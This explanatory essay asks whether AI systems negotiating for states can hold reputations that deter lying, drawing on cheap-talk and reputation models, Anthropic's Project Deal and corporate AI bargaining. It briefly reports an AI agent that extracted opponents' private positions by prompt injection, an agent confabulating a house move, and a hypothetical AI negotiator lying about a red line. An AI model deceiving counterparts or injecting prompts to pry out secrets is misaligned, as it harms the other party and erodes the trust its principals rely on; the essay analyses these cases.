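# Can AI negotiators carry the reputations that discourage states from lying to each other?

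## What would it mean for an AI to negotiate for a state?

An AI negotiator is an AI system that exchanges statements or offers with another party on a state's behalf. The state, or its government, is the principal, meaning the party the negotiator acts for. States that expect to deal with each other again have a reason not to be caught lying, because a government that catches another in a lie may not believe what it says next. It is an open question whether that restraint still works when the negotiator is software, because a ministry can alter, copy or replace software in ways that are impossible with an ambassador.

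Suppose two states share a river. The upstream government tells its AI negotiator that the government will release up to 40 cubic metres of water a second in the dry season, but would prefer to release less. The downstream delegate asks for 40. The AI negotiator replies that 30 is a red line, and that the talks will end if the delegate insists on more. The delegate signs at 30. A year later the upstream instructions leak, and the downstream ministry learns that the true limit was 40. If an ambassador had drawn that red line, the ministry would know to doubt that ambassador at the next round. But the upstream government has since switched to another company's model, which has never told anyone anything false, and the downstream delegate has to decide whether to believe it.

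### Lies, bluffs, silence and mistakes

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the listener will believe it. A bluff is a false claim about what one will do or accept, such as a threat one does not mean to carry out. The red line at 30 was both a lie and a bluff. If the AI negotiator had claimed that the upstream reservoir was half empty when it was full, that would have been a lie but not a bluff, because the claim is about the reservoir, not the government's intentions.

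An honesty rule that forbids lies therefore also forbids deliberate bluffs, unless its drafters make an exception for them. One argument for the exception is that bargainers expect some posturing about limits, and a government may reject any rule that stops its agent from posturing. But when two sides haggle over a single number, they have the most reason to lie about their limits, and a rule with the exception would have allowed the 30. Such a rule would still forbid lies about reservoirs, troop positions or missile stocks.

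Bluffs are also harder to prove afterwards than false statements of fact, because governments change their minds. Suppose the upstream cabinet would have refused anything above 30 in March, but relented in May. The red line was true in March, but the delegate who sees it abandoned later cannot tell whether it was a bluff or the policy changed without knowing what the instructions were when the line was stated.

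An AI negotiator that withholds its government's limit by declining to discuss it tells no lie, and an ordinary honesty rule would permit it. But the system has to decline whether or not it has room to move. If it denies having room when it has none and declines to comment only when it has some, declining reveals that it has room. The system must also keep the limit secret when opponents try to extract it. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes a study, led by MIT researchers, of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One of the high-performing agents tricked opposing agents into revealing their private positions by prompt injection, which means planting text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. A true statement chosen to mislead falls between withholding and lying. "We have never released more than 30" may be accurate and still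 leave the delegate with the wrong idea of the limit. The definition of a lie does not cover such statements, so drafters who want to forbid them have to add a clause.

An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes is true, as when the AI negotiator quotes last year's limit from an outdated file. A rule can't usefully forbid such errors, but it can require the agent to correct any that are discovered. It is hard to tell what a machine believed, but a rough test is often enough. Did its instructions or records contain the true figure, and did the false one help its side? For the red line at 30, both answers are yes.

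Other cases are less clear. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran among its staff, agents built on the company's model Claude bought and sold employees' belongings. One agent excused a slow reply by telling another that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic classed such details as confabulation and suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online. The statement was false, because an AI system has no home to move into, but it is hard to find anyone it was meant to benefit.

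The principal can also lie while the agent does not. If the upstream ministry's instructions give 30 as its limit when it would actually accept 40, the AI negotiator passes on a falsehood without lying. A rule that binds only the agent would not prevent this.

### Weights, versions and instances

"The AI" that drew the red line has several parts, and a ministry can change each of them separately. The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. Together with the surrounding software and the instructions, they determine how it behaves. The instructions are the text that the operator supplies before a conversation starts, which sets out the mandate, the limits and the tone to take. Memory, if a system has any, consists of stored notes or transcripts that the software later feeds back to the model. Without memory, a model that made a promise on Monday has no record of it on Tuesday.

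One fixed set of weights together with its instructions and software is a version. One running copy of a version is an instance.

Project Deal shows that an AI negotiator's model and its instructions can vary separately. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their answers were used to write separate instructions for each person's agent. Anthropic then ran four markets in parallel, only one of which led to real exchanges of goods. In two of them every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, so the same model with the same instructions represented each employee in both markets. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, with the instructions unchanged.

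The weights made a measurable difference. Selling the same broken folding bicycle for the same seller to the same buyer, an Opus agent got $65 and a Haiku agent got $38. Across items that sold at least twice, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. The employees barely noticed which model had represented them, and gave the two models' deals nearly identical ratings for fairness. This was a pilot with volunteers from one company, and it measured prices, not honesty. Still, it suggests that a rival who knew an AI negotiator's instructions but not its weights could misjudge how it would bargain.

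Four kinds of change matter for what follows:

- An *update* alters the instructions or the software and leaves the weights alone. Raising the upstream limit from 40 to 45 is an update, and so is adding an order never to misstate it.
- A *retraining* alters the weights themselves by further training. The product may keep its name.
- A *copy* is another instance of the same version. It behaves according to the same weights and instructions, but it knows what the first instance promised only if the two share a memory.
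- A *replacement* puts a different model in the old one's place.

All of these except the copy create a new version. A rival in the negotiation may see no sign of any of them.

In early 2026 the US State Department replaced the model behind its internal chatbot, StateChat, which had been running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On February 27 President Trump ordered government agencies to drop Anthropic's products. Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026), drawing on Reuters, said the order followed a showdown over guardrails on the technology. Within days a departmental memo announced that StateChat would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now". Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reported that the chatbot's data now ended in May 2024, while a source familiar with the earlier system said its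 training data ran to June 2025.

StateChat, a chatbot that does not negotiate, kept its name when its underlying model changed. The model changed because of a dispute between a government and a supplier, not because of how the chatbot had performed. An AI negotiator with a long record of honest dealing could also be replaced under the same name, for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

### Four degrees of delegation

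The more a ministry delegates to an AI system, the further a false statement by the system can get before an official has a chance to stop it. At the lowest level of delegation, the system helps a diplomat prepare by summarising cables, researching the other side or playing the opponent in a rehearsal, and the diplomat does the talking. At the next level, it drafts messages or treaty clauses, and an official decides whether to send them. In both cases, a person speaks or signs every sentence that reaches the other side. At the third level, the system bargains directly with the other side within set limits, and an official accepts or rejects the result. At the highest level, the system makes binding offers, which commit the state once the other side accepts them.

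The move from drafting to bargaining subject to approval matters most for honesty, because the approval covers the deal and not the conversation that led to it. An upstream minister who reviews an agreement at 30 cubic metres sees a good result but may never read the message that produced it.

In 2025 and 2026 foreign ministries and international bodies mostly described their own uses of AI as preparation. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) was among the more cautious. Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026) records that Seema Malhotra, a junior minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that staff routinely used AI for administration, research and arranging information into templates, but not for drafting policy advice. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, in June, she added that Microsoft Copilot was the only generative AI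 tool cleared for use in the department. David Lammy had set out a larger ambition nine months before the April answer. In *Foreign Secretary Speech*, he promised to bring AI "to the centre of the FCDO's policy machine", while insisting on careful human judgement and on people's ability to build trust.

Other diplomats have used AI in preparation that came closer to the bargaining itself. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) reports that American diplomats at a one-day event had built chatbots for negotiation training, and that one officer had used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a speech, digest cables and draft strategic recommendations in an afternoon. Climate negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn in July 2025 and used AI to rank their priorities and look for common ground, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global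 climate negotiations* (2025).

The UN's political affairs department (DPPA) trains its officers to use generative AI for conflict analysis and briefings. It also runs a platform on which senior officials consult up to 1,000 people at once, in their own languages, on matters such as ceasefires. AI handles communication with outsiders on this platform, but it looks for points of consensus and makes no offers on anyone's behalf.

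Drafting with AI is common too. The US State Department's chat tool reaches 62,000 employees, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a page from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances US government computing projects. Drafting diplomatic cables was a large part of the case for the tool, since staff produced an average of 6,300 a day in 2023. Britain's Department for Business and Trade uses AI for first drafts and requires human review of the output, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2026).

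In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's special representative for foreign investment and economic cooperation, went further than the British ministers. He said that one can ask an AI system what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then how to make the text reflect Russia's position more fully (quoted in APN, *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах*, 2026). The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal took this to be about a peace deal with Ukraine, though Dmitriev named no particular agreement in the quoted remarks (*Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения*, 2026). APN noted that it was unclear whether he meant a Russian model, since he had shortly before described conversations about Russia with Grok, an American one.

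South Korea plans to use AI for more than drafting. *Full-Scale Launch of “AI in Diplomacy”* (2025), from the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a three-year project that starts with assistants for internal work and is to move on to "agentic AI for the establishment of strategies". That AI would be used to decide what to seek in talks, and the announcement does not mention letting a system conduct them.

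None of these official pages and press reports describes an AI system that trades offers with another government, even subject to approval, and no public case of an AI making binding offers for a state has turned up. Such a system may still exist, since a ministry might well keep it secret. The same reporting mentions armed forces only as customers. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* lists the Pentagon among the agencies moving away from Anthropic and mentions its deal with OpenAI, but neither concerns negotiation. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, predicts that AI will remain a tool for diplomats in the short term.

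### Autonomous bargaining at Walmart

Companies already use fully autonomous AI negotiators. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, divide commercial practice into assisted, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous stages, which correspond roughly to the degrees of autonomy a ministry could allow. PYMNTS names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as firms whose AI negotiators reach binding terms, but Revilla and Saenz found that the firms differ in how much they let the AI decide. Walmart lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods with no human approval. At Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement, and Vodafone's system was semi-autonomous.

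Walmart tells an AI system its budget and needs, and the system negotiates by chat with the supplier's human representative, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*. Pactum, the firm that supplies the software, says in its product description, *Capture savings*, that the customer sets rules and thresholds before launch and that anything outside them goes to the customer's staff. In figures published around 2023, Pactum said the system could negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once, closed deals with 68% of those it approached, and saved Walmart 3% on average. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that about three-quarters of the suppliers preferred it to a human buyer and that deals took days instead of weeks.

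These negotiations have the same structure as the river talks. Walmart's budget plays the role of the 40 cubic metres. The system knows the figure but the supplier doesn't, so a supplier who hears that a price is final has to decide whether to believe it. The stakes and remedies are very different. Each deal is for cheap, routine goods, and Revilla and Saenz are clear that the company, not the software, answers for the tool's mistakes. A supplier who feels cheated can complain to Walmart, sue over the contract or sell to someone else. The downstream state cannot move to another river and may have no court to go to, so it has little to rely on next time except its own judgement of what to believe.

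## How does the prospect of future dealings discourage lying?

In a one-off negotiation, the downstream delegate should have ignored the red line at 30. The upstream government wanted to release as little water as possible, so it had reason to draw that line whether its true limit was 30 or 40, and the delegate learned nothing from hearing it. Economists call such statements cheap talk because they require no sacrifice to make and bind no one. If the two sides expect to negotiate again, cheap talk can be informative, but only when the speaker stands to lose enough from a lie.

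### Why rivals have little reason to believe each other

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why governments fight when war is costly. Two governments that knew how a war would end could do better by agreeing on that outcome in advance. Suppose they are dividing $100 and each would lose $20 by fighting. If each has an even chance of winning everything, each can expect $30 on average from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if both are certain of winning, each holds out for at least $80, and no split can satisfy them. Two rational governments can disagree like this only if each knows something the other doesn't, such as how good its army is or how much hardship its public will accept. This leaves the question of why they don't simply tell each other.

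Fearon argues that each government also wants a good deal, and it gets a better one by seeming stronger or more determined than it is. In his model, state A decides how much to take from state B, which then fights or gives in. A does not know how bad a war would be for B. If B could first make an announcement that persuaded A to take less, B would make it whether or not it would ever fight, so A would learn nothing from it. Unless A picks its demands at random, it takes what it would have taken without the announcement, and the chance of war is the same.

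German leaders reasoned in much this way in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, Fearon suggests, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder to back down.

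A government can make its words more believable by taking steps it would hesitate to take if it did not mean to fight. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making statements that would lose a leader support at home if they proved false. But some of these steps also bring war closer, and few of them suit an argument over cubic metres.

Even a government whose word everyone trusted would sometimes keep quiet. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan might have won concessions by explaining why its chances were better than Russia thought, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe the explanation. A reputation for honesty would have solved that problem, but if the Russians had believed the explanation,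 they could have prepared for the attack.

Rivals seldom disagree about everything, and some information can get through where their interests overlap. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows a number and a listener who acts on what the speaker says. They found that the speaker reports, in effect, only the range in which the number lies. (Their theorem is correct, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof and supplied a new one.)

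Suppose an upstream government knows how much water the river will carry next season, on a scale where every level from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A downstream ministry wants farmers to plant exactly as much as the water will support. The upstream government wants them to plant 10 units less, so that nobody presses it for extra water. For each side, the harm grows with the square of the gap between what it wants planted and what the farmers plant. The ministry can't trust an exact forecast, because the government would understate it by 10 units. But it can believe a forecast that says only "low", for any level under 70, or "high", for any level above. The ministry has 35 units planted if it hears "low" and 85 if it hears "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true level is 70, the government wants 60 units planted, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it doesn't care which word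 it uses. Below 70 it prefers the result of saying "low", and above 70 the result of saying "high", so it has no reason to lie.

If the government wanted the farmers to plant 25 units less instead of 10, even the two words would be useless, because it would say "low" every time. According to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), no statement can be informative when one side's gain is always the other's loss, or when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. The red line at 30 is an example of the second case, since the upstream government always wants the delegate to ask for less.

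### Sartori's model of diplomacy

Fearon added in a footnote that his conclusion also changes if the parties are likely enough to meet again in similar circumstances, because they can then build reputations. In *The Might of the Pen*, the political scientist Anne Sartori (2002) based a theory of diplomacy on reputation, but a different kind from the one governments usually worry about.

A party's reputation for resolve is what others infer about its willingness to fight or stand firm from its record, and its reputation for honesty is what they infer from that record about whether to believe its statements. A government that concedes an issue, admitting it is not worth a fight, may look less resolute but more honest. Some governments have accepted heavy losses to look resolute. Fearon notes that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

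Sartori treats diplomacy as cheap talk in a game that goes on indefinitely, in which similar states find themselves in different situations over time. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Two states fall into a dispute. One of them knows privately whether the issue is worth fighting over. The answer varies from dispute to dispute, so its past conduct is a poor guide to how much it cares this time.
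2. That state says whether it will fight. Saying so costs nothing.
3. The other state gives way or presses on. If it presses on and the speaker backs down, the bluff is out in the open.
4. Another dispute begins. If nobody has recently caught the speaker bluffing, the other side takes its word seriously. If somebody has, the other side discounts what it says for a time.

No court enforces honesty between states, so speakers need their own reasons to tell the truth, and listeners need their own reasons to trust only speakers with good reputations. Listeners do this because a speaker with a good reputation has a reason to protect it by telling the truth, while a speaker whom nobody believes gains nothing from honesty and might say anything. Speakers protect their reputations because some future dispute will matter a great deal to them. If a government is caught bluffing over a minor issue,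 others won't believe its later sincere warning about a vital one, and it will have to fight or lose. Governments therefore often concede minor issues instead of bluffing, and others believe them when they say they will not concede.

Suppose the two states on the river have a dispute every year, and one dispute in four is vital to the upstream government. If the downstream state believes the upstream government's warning in a vital year, the upstream government avoids a confrontation in which it would have lost 4 units. Being believed is therefore worth 1 unit a year on average, although it brings nothing in most years. A ministry looking at a single minor dispute could easily overlook that value.

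The mathematics is best read in the appendix of Sartori's book *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), because the article's equations contain typographical errors, according to a note on MIT Sloan's *Research & Publications* page. Sartori also tested the theory statistically against past disputes. There are other accounts of how costless talk between adversaries can work, and Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024) lists Sartori's mechanism among several ways in which private exchanges may change what states believe about each other's intentions.

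### Reputation as a guess about character

In Sartori's theory, a liar need not be a worse kind of state than the rest. Other models treat reputation as a belief about a hidden, lasting trait of the speaker, which economists call its type.

The best-known example is about a reputation for toughness rather than honesty. A chain store faces a series of possible competitors, one town at a time. A competitor that enters does well if the store tolerates it, and loses money if the store starts a price war, which also costs the store. The store's only reason to fight is to scare off later competitors, so it won't fight in the last town, where none remain. Fighting in the second-last town would therefore gain it nothing either, and the competitor there can work this out. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters, even though one might expect the store to fight the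 first few as a warning to the rest.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by letting the competitors suspect that the store might be of a rare type that benefits from price wars. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early entrants, because a single retreat would prove that it was ordinary, and every later competitor would enter. Suppose the competitors put the chance of the rare type at one in ten, and each stands to gain as much from a tolerant store as it would lose in a price war. By Kreps and Wilson's formula, they stay out of every town until the last three, however many towns there are. If they put the chance at one in a hundred, they stay out until the last six. In a long game, a slight doubt about the store's type is therefore enough to protect it until near the end.

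In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) applied similar reasoning to trust between a listener and an informant whose motives the listener does not know. The informant becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and useful information. Even an enemy has a reason to do this while the stakes are low, so that it can exploit the listener's trust with a lie when the gain is large enough. A long honest record is therefore good evidence that an informant is telling the truth about ordinary matters, but weaker evidence when the stakes are unusually high. Levine (2021), by contrast, studies equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) in which a player with a good reputation stays honest and keeps it.

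The model in *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) is closer to diplomacy, because a speaker sometimes breaks a promise through no fault of its own. An honest type announces whatever suits it but keeps its word whenever it can, while an opportunist says and does what it likes. Listeners don't know which type they face. They hear the current promise and see only whether the speaker kept its past promises, not why it broke any. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient speaker of either type does almost as well in every equilibrium as if it could bind itself in advance, provided that when it makes a promise it usually knows what it will be able to do.

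That result is reassuring for an upstream government that promises to release 40 cubic metres and occasionally has a drought. It is less helpful for claims about facts. Fudenberg and colleagues concentrate on promises partly because outsiders may struggle to verify the facts afterwards. They also show that a reputation for reporting facts truthfully does not by itself guarantee the same benefit, because the listeners in their model care about what the speaker will do. An accurate report on a reservoir does not commit the government to releasing water.

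The two families of models can lead to opposite predictions about whether a speaker with a bad record will lie again. If a lie reveals a bad character, a second lie becomes more likely. But *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2010) considers traders who all have the same character and differ only in how strong a temptation each meets on a given day. Buyers count each trader's recorded betrayals, or black marks, and stop trusting anyone who reaches a limit. Traders with more black marks are then less likely to betray, because they are closer to losing buyers' trust. The downstream ministry can't tell from the leaked instructions which kind of record it is looking at, since an ordinary government facing an unusual temptation would have left the same evidence as a habitual liar.

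### The arithmetic of one lie

In all these models, a speaker weighs an immediate gain against a later loss, and a simple condition covers the basic case. Let *g* be the immediate gain from a lie, *v* the value of being believed in each later round, and *p* the chance that the lie is discovered before the next round. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of a benefit of 1 that arrives one round later. If *d* is 0.9 and each round lasts a year, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it arrives in one year and 0.81 if it arrives in two.

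Suppose first that a liar who gets caught is never believed again. The liar loses *v* in every later round, which in present terms comes to

*v·d + v·d² + v·d³ + … = v·d / (1 − d)*

The loss happens only if the lie comes out, so its expected size is *p* times that sum. Honesty pays if

*g ≤ p·v·d / (1 − d)*

In the river example, being believed is worth 1 a year, claiming a false red line in a minor year gains 3, the chance of exposure is one half and *d* is 0.9. The expected loss from lying is 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 4.5. This is more than the gain of 3, so the upstream government should tell the truth.

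This margin can easily disappear. If distrust lasts for *T* rounds instead of for ever, the expected loss is *p·v·d·(1 − dᵀ) / (1 − d)*. With ten rounds of distrust, the loss falls to about 2.93, which is too little to deter the lie. Eleven rounds would be just enough. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected loss from lying | Does a lie worth 3 pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent distrust, as above | 4.50 | No |
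| Distrust lasts ten rounds | 2.93 | Yes |
| Distrust starts four rounds late | 2.95 | Yes |
| Chance of exposure is 0.3 | 2.70 | Yes |
| Discount factor is 0.8 | 2.00 | Yes |
| An honest speaker has a 5% chance each round of a false accusation that sticks | 2.79 | Yes |

The last row follows the logic of Aperjis and colleagues, who allow for records that miss lies and records that report lies nobody told. False accusations make honesty a less reliable way to keep a good name. They also make the good name worth less, since the speaker will probably lose it to a false accusation eventually. If the chance of a false accusation each round is *q*, the expected loss from lying becomes *(p − q)·v·d / (1 − d(1 − q))*. In this example, a 5% rate of false accusation reduces that loss more than shortening distrust from permanent to ten years. A ministry that calls its rival a liar on thin evidence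 therefore weakens the rival's reason to be honest.

The victim of a lie may also not want to go through with permanent distrust. A downstream ministry that ignores every future forecast from upstream will plant the wrong amount year after year. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, compare this to a parent who threatens never to believe a child again. Once the child has lied, both would be better off talking it over and starting afresh, but a speaker who expects to be forgiven has less to fear from lying.

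Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that if the two sides can always renegotiate, no arrangement that survives gives the listener anything close to the best result that a threat of permanent distrust could support. In the efficient arrangements that survive, the listener gives something up. The speaker may tell the truth while the listener refrains from fully exploiting it, or the speaker may exaggerate a little while the listener knowingly acts as though the exaggeration were true. The proof assumes that each side can see the other's whole strategy after every round, which no ministry can do. However, Kivinen and Kuzmics argue that it is essentially enough for each side to see the facts, the statement and the action taken.

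In the river example, this suggests that a delegate who hears an honest 40 should not always insist on all 40. If the two sides settle at 36 when the upstream government admits its limit, falsely claiming a red line of 30 saves that government 6 cubic metres instead of 10. Rewarding honesty this way makes *g* smaller, so a shorter or milder punishment is enough to deter the lie.

### When the restraint fails

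The formula shows three of the things that reputation depends on: the chance of exposure, the value of the future and the size of the temptation. Others enter the formula through *v*.

If distrust is permanent and the other figures in the river example stay the same, honesty is the better choice only when a lie has at least a one-in-three chance of being exposed. A false claim that a reservoir is half empty easily meets that threshold, because a satellite can photograph the reservoir and may expose the lie within a week. But a negotiating limit is recorded only in instructions and cabinet minutes, and may stay secret for decades. Reputation therefore does least to discourage lies about limits, which are the lies bargainers have most reason to tell.

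A state must also value future dealings enough for them to discourage lying, which at the same figures means *d* must be at least about 0.86. A government that expects to fall within the year will discount more steeply than that, and a government that rarely negotiates will in effect do the same. If two states discount by a tenth each year but meet only every five years, *d* between meetings is about 0.59. If being believed is still worth 1 at each meeting, the expected loss from a lie is only 0.72.

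Other states also have to share the record. Suppose the upstream government deals with four neighbours and values its credibility with each equally. If only the neighbour it cheated hears about the lie, the other three keep trusting the government, and its expected loss from lying falls from 4.5 to about 1.1. The shared record can be simple. In Fudenberg and colleagues' paper, listeners see only a list of promises kept and broken, and in Aperjis and colleagues' paper, buyers see a single number.

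The record also has to belong to something that lasts. The carrier of a reputation is the entity others attach the record to, which might be a state, a leader, a company or an AI model. In the market that Aperjis and colleagues describe, a newcomer with a blank record replaces each trader who leaves, so a trader's chance of surviving to the next round works like a discount factor. Suppose the downstream ministry blames the ambassador rather than the state, and the ambassador has an 80% chance of still being in the post a year later. Distrust then ends when a successor arrives, and the expected loss from a lie drops to about 1.3. A government can also replace its ambassador early, and it can replace an AI negotiator in an afternoon.

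The formula also assumes that the same party gains *g* from a lie and later loses *v*. In a real government, the minister who approves the false red line may take credit for the water saved, while a successor has to negotiate with neighbours who no longer believe what the government says. For that minister, *d* may be close to zero even if the state expects to share the river for centuries. Reputation restrains a government only if the people who decide whether to lie care about its credibility after they leave.

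Even when all of this holds, a government will lie if the prize is large enough. With an expected loss of 4.5 from lying, the upstream government tells the truth when a lie would gain it less than that and lies when it would gain more. The downstream ministry can't tell from years of honest dealing over small matters how large a prize would prompt a lie. A known last round also removes the deterrent, because the liar has no later dealings to lose. War can combine a large prize with a last round. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight it out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However many times they expect to meet, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal later, because the one who trusted wrongly may be dead. Two states face the same problem if a surprise attack would decide a war between them. A promise not to attack then offers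 very little assurance, however honest the government making it has been.

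## Do states or their leaders pay for being caught in a lie?

The evidence that states suffer for backing down is much stronger than the evidence that they suffer for lying. The two are easy to confuse because a government that threatens war and then gives way has both backed down and made a threat that turned out to be false. Other governments may decide that it is weak, that it bluffs, or both, and historical records rarely show which.

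### The record of past disputes

The most direct statistical test of a reputation for honesty is in Sartori's *Deterrence by Diplomacy*. Sartori's theory predicts that other states will discount threats from a state they recently caught bluffing, and will be readier to escalate a dispute with it. Sartori tested this against past international disputes, then examined whether a defender's reputation for honesty also affects whether other states start disputes with it and whether it attempts deterrence. The results favoured the theory, in that governments with better reputations for honesty had more success with diplomacy.

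A test like this has to infer bluffs from conduct, because a list of dispute outcomes can't show whether a government that gave way had been bluffing or had changed its mind, as the upstream cabinet had when it relented in May.

Sartori also examines China's 1950 warnings that it would enter the Korean War. American officials dismissed them as bluffs, and China entered the war. For Sartori, the case illustrates how bluffing can hurt a state's diplomacy. It is also the outcome the theory warns about most, in which a state tells the truth about a vital matter and is not believed. But the Americans may have distrusted the messenger as much as the Chinese government, because one of the clearest warnings came through India's ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, whom they considered unreliable.

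The larger body of evidence is about resolve. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, used a database of 2,332 militarised incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. For every pair of countries in every year, they recorded whether the first had started a dispute with the second. They tracked who started each dispute because a humiliated government sometimes picks a fight to restore its image. If they had counted disputes regardless of who started them, countries that had backed down might have seemed to be challenged more often because of disputes they started themselves.

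Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo gave a country a bad record if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good record if it had used force and won. They left out ambiguous results, such as Egypt's in the 1973 war, which it lost on the battlefield but which made it look determined because it had chosen to fight a stronger enemy. A record counted in full the year after the dispute, then lost a tenth of its original weight each year until it reached zero. They also controlled for military strength, distance, alliances, democracy and major-power status.

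Countries that get into many disputes have more chances to back down and also face more challenges. Before Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo adjusted for this, a country that had backed down the previous year was more than two and a half times as likely to be challenged as one that had not backed down in ten years. After the adjustment, it was still more than twice as likely. The effect also held when they used a different database of crises, and when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time.

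| Country facing a possible challenge | Compared with | Its chance of a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded last year | No yielding in ten years | More than twice as high |
| Yielded last year, counting only challengers to whom it had not yielded | No yielding in ten years | About 60% higher |
| Yielded last year over territory, counting only new challenges over territory | No yielding over territory in ten years | More than 15 times as high |
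| No military victory in ten years | Fought and won last year | 50% higher |

These are increases in a small risk, since most pairs of countries have no militarised dispute in most years. The second row still matters because the theory in the previous section requires other states to share the record. Countries that had only watched a dispute seem to have drawn a lesson from it, though a weaker one than the country that had won the concession did.

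The third row suggests that a state's record on one subject may matter little on another. Yielding over other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on new territorial challenges. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, likewise argue that reputation has a weaker and more complicated effect on whether states comply with treaties than most scholars assume. If reputations for honesty are just as narrow, a lie about river levels might do the upstream government little harm in its trade talks.

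A critic replied in War on the Rocks, a magazine on foreign policy and defence, that the answer depends on what "reputation" means. The critic accepted that a state's past behaviour probably influences its potential adversaries. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measured past wins and concessions, not what anyone thought of them. A challenger might have picked on a country that had yielded because the challenger thought it lacked will, or because the challenger knew about a weakness that the estimates of military strength missed. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also chose the ten-year fade for their main measure, and tried other rates of decay as a check, so the figure isn't a finding about how long memories last. There is therefore no good historical estimate of the number of rounds of distrust, which decided whether a lie was worthwhile in the river example.

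The more serious limitation for studying honesty is that their measure counts two very different kinds of government as having yielded. One admits at once that an issue is not worth a fight. The other threatens, meets resistance and then gives way. Sartori's theory implies that the first has protected its credibility and the second has damaged it. A government that honestly concedes a minor issue may therefore face more challenges, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's estimates suggest, but also find that rivals take its later refusals more seriously, as Sartori expects. A foreign minister deciding whether to concede would have to weigh one effect against the other.

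### Did leaders look at each other's records?

Several scholars have searched the archives for evidence that leaders judged their rivals by past conduct, and found little. Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and international politics*, studied a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. Mercer draws on social psychology to explain why. People tend to attribute conduct they dislike to the other party's character, and conduct they like to circumstances. When an adversary backs down, its rival is pleased, attributes the retreat to the situation, and draws no conclusion about what the adversary will do next time. When the adversary stands firm, the rival concludes that it is stubborn. An adversary can therefore gain a reputation for resolve but not for weakness.

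Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's estimates count against the second half of that claim, since states that backed down did face more challenges. But Mercer's psychology also has an implication for honesty, which Mercer did not test in the crises he studied. Victims dislike being lied to, so they would blame the liar's character. A truthful statement helps the listener, who would attribute it to circumstances, such as the speaker having had no reason to lie that day. A state could therefore easily become known as a liar but would struggle to become known as honest, however long it told the truth.

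Daryl Press was just as sceptical in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), which examined how Nazi leaders judged their opponents in the 1930s and how American policymakers judged the Soviet Union during the Cold War. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's summary, Press found that both groups judged an opponent by its power and what it had at stake, and found no evidence that either group predicted what an opponent would do from its record of backing down. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also cite Ted Hopf's finding that Soviet leaders did not draw conclusions about Europe or East Asia from how the United States had behaved in less important regions.

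According to *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018), an older study of crises by Snyder and Diesing reported "massive evidence" that leaders believe others are judging their resolve, but "little evidence" that others do so.

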